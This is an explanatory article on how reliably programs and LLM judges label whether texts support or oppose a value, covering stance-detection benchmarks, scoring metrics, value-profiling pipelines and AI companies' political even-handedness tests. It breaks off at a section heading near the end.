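# How Reliable Is Automated Judgment of Whether a Text Supports or Opposes a Value?

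## What is being judged, and how accuracy is measured

Stance detection is a natural language processing task in which a program receives a text and the name of a target, then decides whether the author is for the target, against it, or neither. Early systems worked on political debates in online forums, and later ones on social media. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (AlDayel and Magdy, 2020) traces a sudden rise in publications to 2016, when a public competition supplied the first benchmark of labelled tweets.

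Researchers and developers now also use this judgment to find out whether a body of text, or the output of a language model, supports a stated value such as freedom of speech. They have software label many passages, then combine the labels into an alignment score, a single number for how far the texts support the value. The software is often an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to pick the label. The usefulness of the score depends first on what each label means and how anyone would know that it is right.

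### One text, several targets

Stance is the position a text takes towards a target, which can be a person, a policy, a claim or a value. A text therefore has no stance without a target. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues), the paper that describes the 2016 competition, gives this tweet as an example: "The pregnant are more than walking incubators, and have rights!" The right label is "favor" if the target is "legalization of abortion", "against" if it is "pro-life movement", and "neither" if it is "Climate Change is a Real Concern", another target from the competition.

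A single word such as "autonomy" is too vague, because it doesn't specify whether the value includes the right to end a pregnancy or to refuse a vaccine. A value proposition removes some of this ambiguity by stating the value as a sentence that a text can support or oppose, such as "people should decide what happens to their own bodies". The tweet above and a tweet calling for compulsory vaccination both refer to this value, but the first supports it and the second opposes it. Whether a text supports or opposes a value is called the direction, which some datasets call valence and others record as "attained" or "constrained".

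*Stance Detection*, Burnham's (2023) guide for political scientists, defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition. The researcher must then write the proposition and decide what counts as support for it. This definition suits values well, but it makes the measurement depend partly on how the proposition is worded.

The tweet about incubators also never mentions abortion, so readers have to infer its stance. Such implicit stances are common. Mohammad and colleagues found that about 65% of the competition's tweets on abortion contain none of the words "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

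### Tone and entailment

Sentiment analysis, an older task, measures whether the language of a text is positive or negative. Social scientists have often used it as a stand-in for stance, but it is a poor one. AlDayel and Magdy cite a tweet that calls climate change the biggest terror threat in the world. Its language is harsh, but it supports the view that climate change is a real concern. They also cite a cheerful tweet about friends who are expecting babies, which carries the hashtag #chooselife and opposes legal abortion.

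Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, measured how well a classifier could identify stance from tone alone. They collected sentiment labels for about 4,000 tweets that already had stance labels. They then scored an idealised classifier that was given every sentiment label and, for each target, mapped sentiment to stance in whichever way worked best. Averaged over five targets, it reached an F-score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 53.1 out of 100. Always guessing the most common stance for the target scored 40.1, and a simple classifier using short strings of words and letters scored 58.0. The idealised classifier's scores varied widely by target. It scored 65.8 on atheism, probably because people who praise God use positive language and oppose atheism, but only 34.3 on climate change, which is worse than always guessing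 the most common stance.

So tone does carry information about stance, but how the two are related depends on the target. AlDayel and Magdy call them independent because the association across the whole dataset is very weak (0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1). That is probably an overstatement. If praise signals support for one target and opposition to another, pooling the targets will hide the relation within each.

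Entailment is more closely related to stance. In the definition Burnham uses, a text entails a hypothesis when a human reader would infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. For example, "The court upheld the abortion law on Tuesday" entails the hypothesis "abortion is legal" without taking a side, while the tweet about incubators takes a side but entails nothing about the law. Entailment and stance match when the hypothesis is about the author, as in "the author supports legal abortion". Burnham treats stance detection as entailment in this sense, which lets researchers use ready-made entailment classifiers without training them on each topic. The choice of hypothesis matters a good deal for values. "People here can say what they like" may entail that speech is free, but its author may be complaining about that freedom.

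### What "neither" covers

Most datasets use the labels "favor", "against" and some version of "neither", although *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (2021) notes that the number of classes runs from two to four. The last label is the troublesome one, because it takes in texts of quite different kinds:

- The text is irrelevant to the target, like the abortion tweet when the target is climate change.
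- The text is balanced. Mohammad and colleagues' example is a tweet crediting Hillary Clinton with "some strengths and some weaknesses".
- The text is unclear, at least to the person labelling it. Burnham found two tweets in the 2016 data that both side with the broadcaster Univision. Annotators marked one as against Donald Trump, apparently because they knew of his quarrel with the network, and marked the other as neutral.

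The organisers of the 2016 competition gave annotators separate options for a neutral stance and for no clue to the stance, but merged the two because fewer than 1% of the tweets were labelled neutral. Other papers define "neutral" differently. In VAST, a widely used English dataset of online comments, crowd workers produced only 350 neutral examples, so its creators added more by pairing comments with randomly chosen other topics (*Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, 2020). "Neutral" in VAST therefore mostly means that a comment is irrelevant to the topic. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reserves "neutral" for texts that praise or criticise both sides, and gives irrelevant texts a separate label. *TruthStance* (2026), a dataset of conversations on the platform Truth Social, labels vague, off-topic and promotional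 replies "neutral".

Depending on the dataset, a good score on the neutral class can thus show that a classifier detects changes of subject or that it recognises even-handedness. People struggle with the class too. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), an Arabic dataset, annotators disagreed mostly about whether a tweet was clear enough to be assigned a side. Current models have the same weakness in some settings. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026), 620 of the 655 errors that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 made on Chinese conversations involved "neutral".

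Merging irrelevant and balanced texts under the label "neither" hides a difference that matters when judging values. Ten thousand recipes and ten thousand careful, two-sided essays on free speech would be counted the same way. Irrelevant texts can also far outnumber the rest. More than 70% of the web documents used in *Exploiting stance hierarchies for cost-sensitive stance detection of Web documents* (2020) were unrelated to the claim, and fewer than 3% disagreed with it.

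### Finding the value in the first place

Stance detection determines whether a text supports or opposes a target chosen in advance, but it does not identify which value the text concerns. Two related fields help with that.

Argument mining analyzes the structure of reasoning in a text. The *TruthStance* annotation guide defines a claim as the main point the author wants readers to accept, and a premise as a statement offered to support it. Values often appear in the premises. For example, "Ban these advertisements, because children cannot judge them" makes a claim about advertising but relies on a duty to protect children.

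Value detection is the task of identifying which values, if any, a text refers to. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) traces the task to work by Kiesel and colleagues in 2022, which grew into a shared competition, ValueEval. ValueEval's label definitions, which *EAVIT* (2025) reproduces, are close to value propositions. The one for freedom of thought begins "It is good to have own ideas and interests" and lists the arguments that count, including those for less censorship. Such a definition partly merges referring to a value with supporting it, and it gives little guidance on how to label an essay defending censorship.

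ValueEval and much other work take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His 1992 theory had ten basic values, meaning goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the ten into 19.

| Group | Values, with the goal of each |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction–thought (developing one's own ideas), self-direction–action (deciding one's own actions), stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
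| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power–dominance (control over people), power–resources (control over material and social resources) |
| Between self-enhancement and conservation | Face (keeping one's public image, avoiding humiliation) |
| Conservation | Security–personal (safety close to home), security–societal (a stable society), tradition (keeping up cultural, family or religious customs), conformity–rules (obeying laws and obligations), conformity–interpersonal (not upsetting others) |
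| Between conservation and self-transcendence | Humility (seeing one's own smallness in the scheme of things) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence–dependability (being reliable to one's group), benevolence–caring (devotion to its welfare), universalism–concern (equality and justice for all), universalism–nature (protecting the environment), universalism–tolerance (accepting people unlike oneself) |

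The values form a circle in which neighbours share a motive and values far apart tend to conflict. For example, insisting on traditional beliefs limits freedom of thought, and always following rules limits freedom of action. A text that supports one value may therefore oppose another that it doesn't mention.

Two features of the theory make it difficult to label texts. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, like the colour wheel, and wrote in 1992 that the theory's divisions of it are arbitrary, so some passages will fall on a boundary whatever the annotator does. The theory is also about people, and Schwartz and colleagues tested it by asking 6,059 adults and students in ten countries to read short descriptions of a person's goals and rate how similar that person was to themselves. Inferring values from a paragraph by an unknown author extends that method, and the questionnaire results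 do not validate this use.

### The 2016 competition

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same data. Task 6 of the 2016 competition set the format that most later stance datasets follow. Its main part had five targets: atheism, "Climate Change is a Real Concern", the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. Teams received 2,914 labelled tweets for training, and the organisers tested their systems on 1,249 more. In a second part, systems had to identify stances towards Donald Trump in 707 tweets, and teams received no labelled examples about him.

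Mohammad and colleagues found the tweets by searching Twitter for hashtags that tended to support a target, oppose it, or do neither. They kept tweets with the hashtag at the end, then deleted it so that a system couldn't learn from the hashtag alone that #HillNo means "against". Such a hashtag is a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being the reason for it. For each tweet, at least eight crowd workers then judged whether they could infer that the author supported the target, opposed it, or was neutral, or whether there was no clue. The majority answer became the gold label, the human label that a dataset treats as correct.

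### Counting right and wrong answers

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of texts on which the program's label matches the gold label. It is misleading when one label dominates, as "against" does in the tweets on atheism. *Stance Reasoner* (2024) reports that this part of the test set has 160 tweets labelled against, 32 in favour and 28 neither. Here is how a hypothetical classifier might label those 220 tweets.

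| | Predicted "against" | Predicted "favor" | Predicted "neither" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold "against" | 120 | 16 | 24 | 160 |
| Gold "favor" | 8 | 20 | 4 | 32 |
| Gold "neither" | 8 | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 136 | 40 | 44 | 220 |

It gets 120 + 20 + 16 = 156 tweets right, an accuracy of 70.9%. Precision asks how many of the tweets with a given predicted label deserve it. For "favor" that is 20 of 40, or 50%. Recall asks how many of the tweets that deserve the label got it, here 20 of 32, or 62.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

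F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 55.6% for "favor", 81.1% for "against" and 44.4% for "neither". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 60.4%. It gives each class equal weight, however rare, which is why *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for unbalanced data.

A rule that always answers "against" would be more accurate than the classifier, with 160 of 220 correct, or 72.7%, even though it finds none of the supporters and the classifier finds most of them. The rule's F1 is 84.2% for "against" and zero for the other two classes, so its macro-F1 is 28.1%.

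The 2016 competition used a variant that averages F1 over "favor" and "against" only. "Neither" tweets still affect the score indirectly, because mislabeling one as "favor" or "against" lowers precision. On this measure, the invented classifier scores 68.3% and the constant rule 42.1%. Many later papers, including Li and colleagues', average over all three classes, so their figures are not comparable with the 2016 ones.

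Nineteen teams entered the main part. The best scored 67.8, using a kind of neural network that is long obsolete, and the organisers' own simple classifier scored 69.0. A rule that ignored the tweet and gave each target its most common stance scored 65.2. It scored this high because the official score pooled all five targets. Most climate tweets were in favour and most of the others were against, so the rule scored points on both classes. When each target is scored separately, the rule averages 40.1. A target-oblivious model does the reverse, classifying the text without seeing the target. A respectable overall score does not rule out either problem.

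All these measures take the gold labels as given. To check the labels themselves, researchers compare annotators with one another, and here too the raw percentage flatters. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The table above can be read as the work of two annotators, one in the rows and one in the columns. They disagree on 64 of 220 tweets, or 29.1%. Together they used "against" 296 times and each of the other two labels 72 times, and two labels drawn at random from these 440 would differ 49.5% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.291/0.495, or about 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. If the second annotator had labeled every tweet "against", the two would have agreed on 72.7% of tweets, but alpha would have been −0.11.

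The 2016 organisers reported raw agreement. On average, 73.1% of a tweet's annotators chose its majority label. The organisers then excluded every tweet on which fewer than 60% agreed, 28% of the total by Mohammad and colleagues' count, and average agreement on the rest rose to 81.9%. The benchmark therefore tests systems only on tweets that most annotators labelled the same way, but a program that labels a whole corpus also has to label the tweets that divide readers.

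## How automated pipelines score texts and models against stated values

Researchers score a whole corpus or a language model against a value by building a pipeline around a stance classifier. The pipeline's programs select texts, find or supply the values, label each text and combine the labels. Published pipelines label different kinds of material, including interviews, imagined actions and pairs of chatbot answers. Their developers have checked some of them against human judgment far more thoroughly than others.

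### Extracting values and testing texts against them

*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline with two halves. The bottom-up half lists the propositions it finds in a text. The top-down half judges direction by classifying a text as resonating with a given proposition, contradicting it or being neutral. The propositions can come from the user, the bottom-up half or both.

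The bottom-up half fills gaps in existing lists of values. The World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, asks about trust in the World Health Organization, but it can't ask about every institution and dispute. Friedman and colleagues call the extracted propositions themes and sort them into three types. Their examples come from maternal health, and two of them concern colostrum, the milk a mother produces just after birth:

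- An observation presents something as a fact, whether or not it is true: "Colostrum boosts newborns' immune systems."
- An evaluation passes judgment on something: "Hospitals in urban areas are corrupt."
- An agenda says what should or should not happen: "Mothers should feed colostrum to their newborns."

Agendas come closest to value propositions. The program also records who holds each theme, the author or someone the text mentions.

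To train the extractor, three annotators wrote out every distinct theme they found in 512 paragraphs from news articles, academic journals, social media and interviews. The team fine-tuned two small language models on 480 of the paragraphs and kept 32 for testing. For the top-down half, the team fine-tuned a version of the compact language model DeBERTa that was already trained on entailment, using 19,804 pairs of a text and a proposition. The pairs came from the World Value Corpus (texts matched with value statements), VAST and the annotators' themes.

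The pipeline then turns the labels into a profile by computing, for each theme, the share of texts that resonate with it and the share that contradict it. If 15 of 25 interviews resonated with "colostrum is dirty", 2 contradicted it and 8 did neither, the theme would get 0.60 and 0.08. Reporting both shares is better than reporting only the difference between them, which would be zero whether the texts were evenly split on a theme or didn't address it at all.

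Friedman and colleagues profiled 50 interviews with mothers in India, half about why a woman might feed her newborn colostrum and half about why she might choose cow's milk. The cow's-milk interviews resonated with the themes that colostrum is dirty and may cause fever or vomiting, and the colostrum interviews contradicted both. Both sets of interviews resonated with the theme that mother's milk is healthy. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about facts and share a concern for the baby's health. A pipeline that tested only the agenda "mothers should feed colostrum" could easily report this factual disagreement as a conflict of values.

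They also profiled 50 comments that they prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to write about colleges dropping standardised admission tests, half for the tests and half against. The two sides disagreed about the quality of the tests, which was nearly guaranteed because the prompts told GPT-4 to call the tests reliable or unreliable. Both sides also strongly supported fair admissions, which is more informative because the prompts did not mention fairness.

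The two halves were validated separately. On the World Value Corpus test set, the top-down classifier reached a micro-F1 of 0.97. Micro-F1 pools all decisions before computing F1, and it equals accuracy when every text gets exactly one label. On tweets from the 2016 competition, which the classifier had not been trained on, it scored 0.78 for the five main targets and 0.71 for Donald Trump. The paper compares these figures with winning scores of 0.67 and 0.56, but the competition averaged F1 over "favor" and "against" only. On that measure, the classifier's published per-class scores give 0.80 and 0.65, so it still beats the 2016 winners, though by less on Trump than the paper suggests. Accuracy on a new corpus should be closer to the tweet figures than to 0.97.

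For the bottom-up half, two judges rated the extracted themes from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a person or a program had written them. They could not tell which were which (F1 of 0.52, about chance). Only two differences were significant. GPT-4, working from 12 examples without fine-tuning, was less concise, and one of the two human annotators wrote better agendas and better themes overall. But with 32 paragraphs, the test could have missed a moderate difference in quality.

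Nobody compared a finished profile with one that people had compiled by hand. Friedman and colleagues call the extracted values "plausible value implications" and warn against attributing them to the texts' writers. They also note that the models learned from single paragraphs and lack the context of a full article.

### Judging actions instead of authors

A text can also describe an action without taking a position on it, and ValuePrism, one of the largest resources in this field, deals only with actions. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset, which links 218,000 values, rights and duties to 31,000 short situations such as "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings". People had typed the situations into the public demo of an earlier moral-judgment model. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each one, explained why, and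 labelled each as supporting the action, opposing it, or doing either depending on context. For the white lie, honesty opposes the action and the friend's well-being supports it.

Crowd workers reviewed a tenth of the dataset. All three workers who saw an item approved it in 91% of cases, and all three accepted the direction label in 87%. Workers could also add missing values but did so only 0.35% of the time. These results are good, but the test was easy because each worker saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and people accept a plausible answer more readily than they arrive at the same answer alone. A separate survey of 613 Americans from varied backgrounds found no significant differences between demographic groups in how much they agreed with the listed values.

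Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, a family of models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Kaleido can generate values for a situation and explain them, and it predicts relevance and direction separately. For relevance, it estimates the probability that a value bears on the situation. The positive training examples for this task were values GPT-4 had listed for the same situation, and the negative ones were values it had listed for other situations. For direction, Kaleido chooses among "supports", "opposes" and "either".

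Kaleido predicted direction much better than relevance. On 700 test items, crowd workers agreed with 92.6% of the largest model's direction labels, compared with 93.1% of GPT-4's. For relevance, 18 people judged each of 700 items, and the share who found a value relevant correlated only weakly with Kaleido's score, at 0.25 to 0.31 depending on model size. This may be partly because GPT-4 had probably already listed all 700 items as relevant, which would leave little variation to predict. The correlation is also weak because Kaleido learned to predict which values GPT-4 would mention, and a value can be worth mentioning without mattering much to people.

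Weak relevance scores cause trouble when a system adds up values. Kaleido's optional overall verdict on an action *a* multiplies the two predictions for each value *v* and sums the products:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here R is relevance and V(v|a) is direction. In the white lie example, support counts as +1 and opposition as −1. If honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and the friend's well-being 0.6, the total is −0.9 + 0.6 = −0.3, a verdict against lying. Swapping the two relevance scores changes the total to +0.3, a verdict in favor of lying, even though both directions are still correct. In one of the researchers' tests, on a collection of everyday social norms, the summed verdicts were right 48.2% of the time, barely better than the 46.7% achieved by always giving the most common answer. Refitting the output to the dataset with a simple statistical model raised accuracy to 63.0%, so the scores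 contained useful information but were poorly scaled.

The direction a model assigns can also depend on how it interprets the situation. In a published example, Kaleido labels law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws as opposing "Driving at the maximum speed of the road". If the maximum speed means the legal limit, both labels are wrong.

None of these figures measure how well a program identifies an author's position. "My brother lied to spare her feelings, and I was ashamed of him" and "My brother lied to spare her feelings, bless him" describe the same action, which goes against honesty, but only the first author sides with honesty. To use Kaleido on a corpus, a researcher would have to extract the action from each text and separately work out whether the author approves of it.

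### Averaging free text into a value profile

Generative psychometrics starts from what an author or a model says. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an alternative to giving language models questionnaires written for people. A language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the paper's experiments) first splits a text into "perceptions", self-contained statements that reveal a value, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A second model, ValueLlama, then judges whether each perception is relevant to each value and whether it supports or opposes that value. Ye and colleagues trained ValueLlama partly on ValuePrism, whose labels for actions came from GPT-4, so those labels also affect how ValueLlama judges statements.

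If ValueLlama puts the probability of relevance above 0.5 and labels the direction "support" or "oppose", the perception's score for that value is

w = p(support) − p(oppose)

Otherwise the value counts as unmeasured for that perception. A perception with a 0.85 probability of supporting universalism and a 0.05 probability of opposing it would score 0.80. The system then averages each value's scores across all of an author's perceptions.

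The average measures how consistently and clearly a text supports a value when the value comes up. It doesn't measure the relative importance of each value, which is how Ye and colleagues describe it. For example, an author who mentions fairness once, with a score of 0.8, ranks above an author who writes about little else and averages 0.7.

ValueLlama was 90.0% accurate on relevance and 91.5% on direction, ahead of Kaleido (83.5% and 82.5%) and GPT-4 Turbo (79.8% and 87.5%). The test used 200 questionnaire-style items for 50 values that Ye and colleagues had held out of training. As described, the set had 146 items that supported their value, 54 that opposed it and no neutral items, so answering "supports" every time would have scored 73% on direction. Human annotators also checked the step that splits text into perceptions, and judged on average that the perceptions met the team's criteria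 in over 85% of cases.

The team then applied the method to 791 blogs. Of 48,888 judgments, 86.6% pointed the same way as the blogger's average for that value, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign of stability. This is little evidence of accuracy, because a judge that labelled nearly everything "support" would look just as stable. For Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the new scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with those from an established method, which counts words from a dictionary of personal values. At least one of the two methods must be measuring something else. Ye and colleagues fairly criticise the dictionary method, which in one blog post counted "friendly" as evidence about the blogger when the word described a classmate, but a few such cases can't show that the new method is right.

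Results for language models look better. Ye and colleagues tested 17 models on questions designed to draw out their values. For four pairs of values that should go together in theory, such as individualism and self-direction, the new scores correlated at 0.57 on average, compared with 0.21 for questionnaires. The team acknowledges, though, that ValueLlama may have learned from its training data which values go together, and that this may have made its scores more coherent. In that case, some of the agreement with theory comes from the judge rather than from the models it scored.

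Predicting an outside outcome is stronger evidence that the scores are valid. A simple classifier using the value scores was 85.6% accurate at identifying which models ranked as safer on a separate benchmark, compared with 56.7% using questionnaires. With only 17 models, accuracy varied widely between repeated trials, with a spread of 14 points for the new method and 26 for questionnaires.

### Grading what models write about political issues

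Political bias tests usually specify the target in the prompt, which makes the judging easier. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from real requests for writing help. They replaced the subject of each request with a blank, producing 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about [issue]". They combined these with 212 issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), to produce about 2.49 million prompts. Their experiments used 1,000 of the templates.

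An LLM judge places each answer on a five-point scale: only positive, mostly positive, neutral or ambivalent, mostly negative, only negative. Refusals get their own label. To choose the judge, two of the researchers labelled 500 answers by hand, disagreeing on 14, and the team compared 13 models with eight prompting setups each. The best combination used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and reached a macro-F1 of 0.77. Merging the "only" and "mostly" labels raised that to 0.88, and the judge almost never confused positive with negative. Picking the best of 104 combinations on the same 500 answers slightly inflates the winner's score, but this is still the most informative validation of any grader described here. The near-perfect human agreement suggests that the answers were much easier to label than tweets.

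Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a majority stance on an issue if at least half of its answers got the same label. All eight models they tested had a majority stance on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 of the 212 issues, and 111 of those stances were positive or negative. Some of these leanings, such as opposition to domestic violence, are uncontroversial, but others, such as support for gender-inclusive language, are politically contested.

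The wording of the issues probably explains part of this pattern. GPT-4o-mini was most consistently neutral on issues like "the ethics of abortion" and "US Democrats and Republicans", and most consistently positive on ones like "the reduction of carbon emissions" and "helping the homeless". The last two are goals, whereas the first two are topics for debate, and it is unclear what supporting them would mean. A value proposition such as "abortion should be legal" would give the judge a definite position to score against.

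For 20 issues, the researchers also compared the models with American voters. They subtracted the share of model answers against an issue from the share in favour, and did the same with votes from a polling website. On the resulting scale from −1 to 1, the models were on average about 0.3 from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican voters. A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but a score near zero can mean different things for voters and models. Voters had to answer yes or no, so a score near zero means they were divided, as Democratic voters were on the death penalty (−0.04). A model can get the same score by writing a balanced text every time.

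Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a similar study from before Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 issues, classified just over 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral towards each issue as worded, and compared the results with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, while xAI's Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. Models could again reach the middle in different ways. GPT did so mostly by writing neutral texts, but a model could also do so by siding with the left on some issues and the right on others.

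### The companies' own tests

AI companies tend to test whether a model treats opposing sides alike. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics. Each pair covers the same topic from opposite political perspectives, for example Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. An LLM judge checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, deep and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports even-handedness scores from 66% for Meta's Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's own two models scored 94% and 95%.

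This score doesn't measure which values a model supports when nobody asks it to take a side. A model that argued equally well for and against censorship on request would get the highest score, whatever it wrote by default.

Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, so it ran two other models as graders for comparison. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs and with another Claude model on 94%. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people. That may well be true, but consistent graders can share the same mistakes, and Anthropic's post doesn't report how often the grader matched human judgments. Raw agreement is also high by chance when nearly everything passes. The six tested models averaged about 90%, and two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would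 agree on 82% of them. Against that baseline, 92% agreement corresponds to a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.56.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the graders' largest disagreement, over Llama 4, to different readings of the same instructions. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a visibly more persuasive case, while Claude failed such pairs. The graders were applying different definitions of even-handedness, so a tested model's score depends on which definition its grader uses.

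Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on the same test without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. A Claude model was again the grader, and the section on the test adds no new check against human raters. The improvement came from requests for funny stories arguing a political position and requests to persuade the user. It amounts to about 46 of the 1,350 pairs, a smaller share than the graders disagreed on in the 2025 comparison. The improvement could still be real if the grader errs in the same way on both models, even though the absolute scores are uncertain.

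In October 2026 Anthropic reported a 99% even-handedness score for its 5.5 models. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, the pages the site checked did not give the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error. In the site's own test, a judge from another company passed two Claude models on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm the 99% figure, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

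OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a different design, with about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's anger, and gives a bias score from 0 to 1. Two older OpenAI models scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. GPT-5 thinking was therefore grading its own answers as well as those of other models. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers written as examples of objectivity, but reports no agreement rate with human raters. The reference answers also scored above zero, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score is real bias.

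### Four steps where errors enter

All these systems choose texts, detect a value, judge whether the text supports or opposes it, and aggregate the results, although some fix a step in advance or combine it with another.

| Step | Friedman and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Röttger and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose text | Interviews or generated comments | Blogs or model answers, split into perceptions | Answers to 1,000 templates per issue | Answers to 1,350 pairs of opposed requests |
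| Detect the value | Extract themes, or take the user's | Relevance above 0.5 | Fixed by the prompt | Fixed by the prompt |
| Judge direction | Resonates, contradicts or neutral | p(support) − p(oppose) | Five-point scale | Compare the two answers |
| Aggregate | Two shares per theme | Mean per value | Majority stance per issue | Average over pairs |

The choice of texts can bias a score before any judging starts. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. That figure describes what users typically see, but most of the responses included in it have no political content. IssueBench, by contrast, could miss rarer issues, because its issues came from groups of similar user prompts, and 39% of the prompts that GPT-4 had classed as political did not fit into any group of at least 15.

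A pipeline that has to detect the value itself can miss relevant texts or include irrelevant ones. Misses do the most harm when they fall mostly on one side. If a detector recognises free speech in slogans defending it but not in arguments for regulating platforms, the texts it keeps will look more favourable to free speech than the whole corpus is, even if every direction label is correct. ValueEval'24, a later round of the value-detection competition, also separated finding a value from deciding its direction, which lets researchers see which step went wrong.

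If support is scored +1, neutrality 0 and opposition −1, mistaking support for neutrality changes a text's score by one point, while mistaking it for opposition changes it by two. Most errors by IssueBench's judge were smaller still, because it confused the labels "only" and "mostly". Overall accuracy counts all these errors equally, so a validation should report which labels the judge confuses.

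Aggregation can mislead even when every label is right. An evenly divided corpus and an indifferent one have the same average, and a majority rule leaves out the minority, which can be nearly half the texts. The score also depends on how items are weighted. Anthropic counts every pair equally, but says an ideal test might give more weight to topics the public cares about. Labelling errors from earlier steps also carry through to the total. They may partly cancel out, but they bias the score if they lean the same way.

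## Finding the value and deciding the direction

The main measurements of how well programs find a value and judge its direction come from the 2024 round of ValueEval, the value-detection competition. The best entries reached a macro-F1 of 0.39 at finding values and 0.83 at judging direction, compared with 0.06 and 0.52 for random guessing. However, the competition measured direction under easier conditions than those in a working pipeline.

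### The 2024 competition

*Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes the data, which contain 74,231 sentences from 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. Over 70 trained annotators marked the passages that refer to any of Schwartz's 19 values. For each value, they recorded whether the passage attains it, constrains it, or leaves this unclear. The annotators often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55), and a team leader for each language then settled the disagreements.

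About half the sentences refer to no value, and only 6% refer to more than one. Annotators found a value in 86% of the Hebrew sentences but only 30% of the French ones. The choice of texts may explain some of this gap, but Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché*, attribute it partly to different annotation styles, which means that similar sentences can have different gold labels in different languages.

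Legkas and colleagues won the detection part with a multilingual language model fine-tuned on the competition's data. Along with each sentence, the model received the two sentences before it and the values already assigned to them. The extra context makes sense because the annotators had read the whole text. The results still varied widely from value to value. The figures below are F1 scores from the best system for each step.

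| Value | Share of sentences | Finding the value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security–societal | 8.6% | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Conformity–rules | 6.1% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Self-direction–action | 3.5% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Universalism–nature | 2.1% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Tradition | 1.3% | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction–thought | 1.2% | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Universalism–tolerance | 1.0% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.00 | 0.74 |

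Rare values are harder to find, but rarity doesn't explain everything. Tradition is about as rare as self-direction–thought, yet the winning system did three times as well on tradition. My best guess is that vocabulary explains the difference, since texts about tradition or nature tend to use recognisable words, while a text can defend independent thinking in almost any words.

Free speech is one of the values that programs detect poorly. ValueEval's definitions put arguments against censorship under freedom of thought, but *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the previous round, treats free speech as a case of self-directed action. A program can easily lose points by choosing the neighbouring value.

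Detectors also find values that aren't there. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), a study of Reddit, lists some of its detector's mistakes. In one, the detector was more than 80% confident that a question about favourite songs to perform live expressed the value of power.

### Why a balanced test flatters a detector

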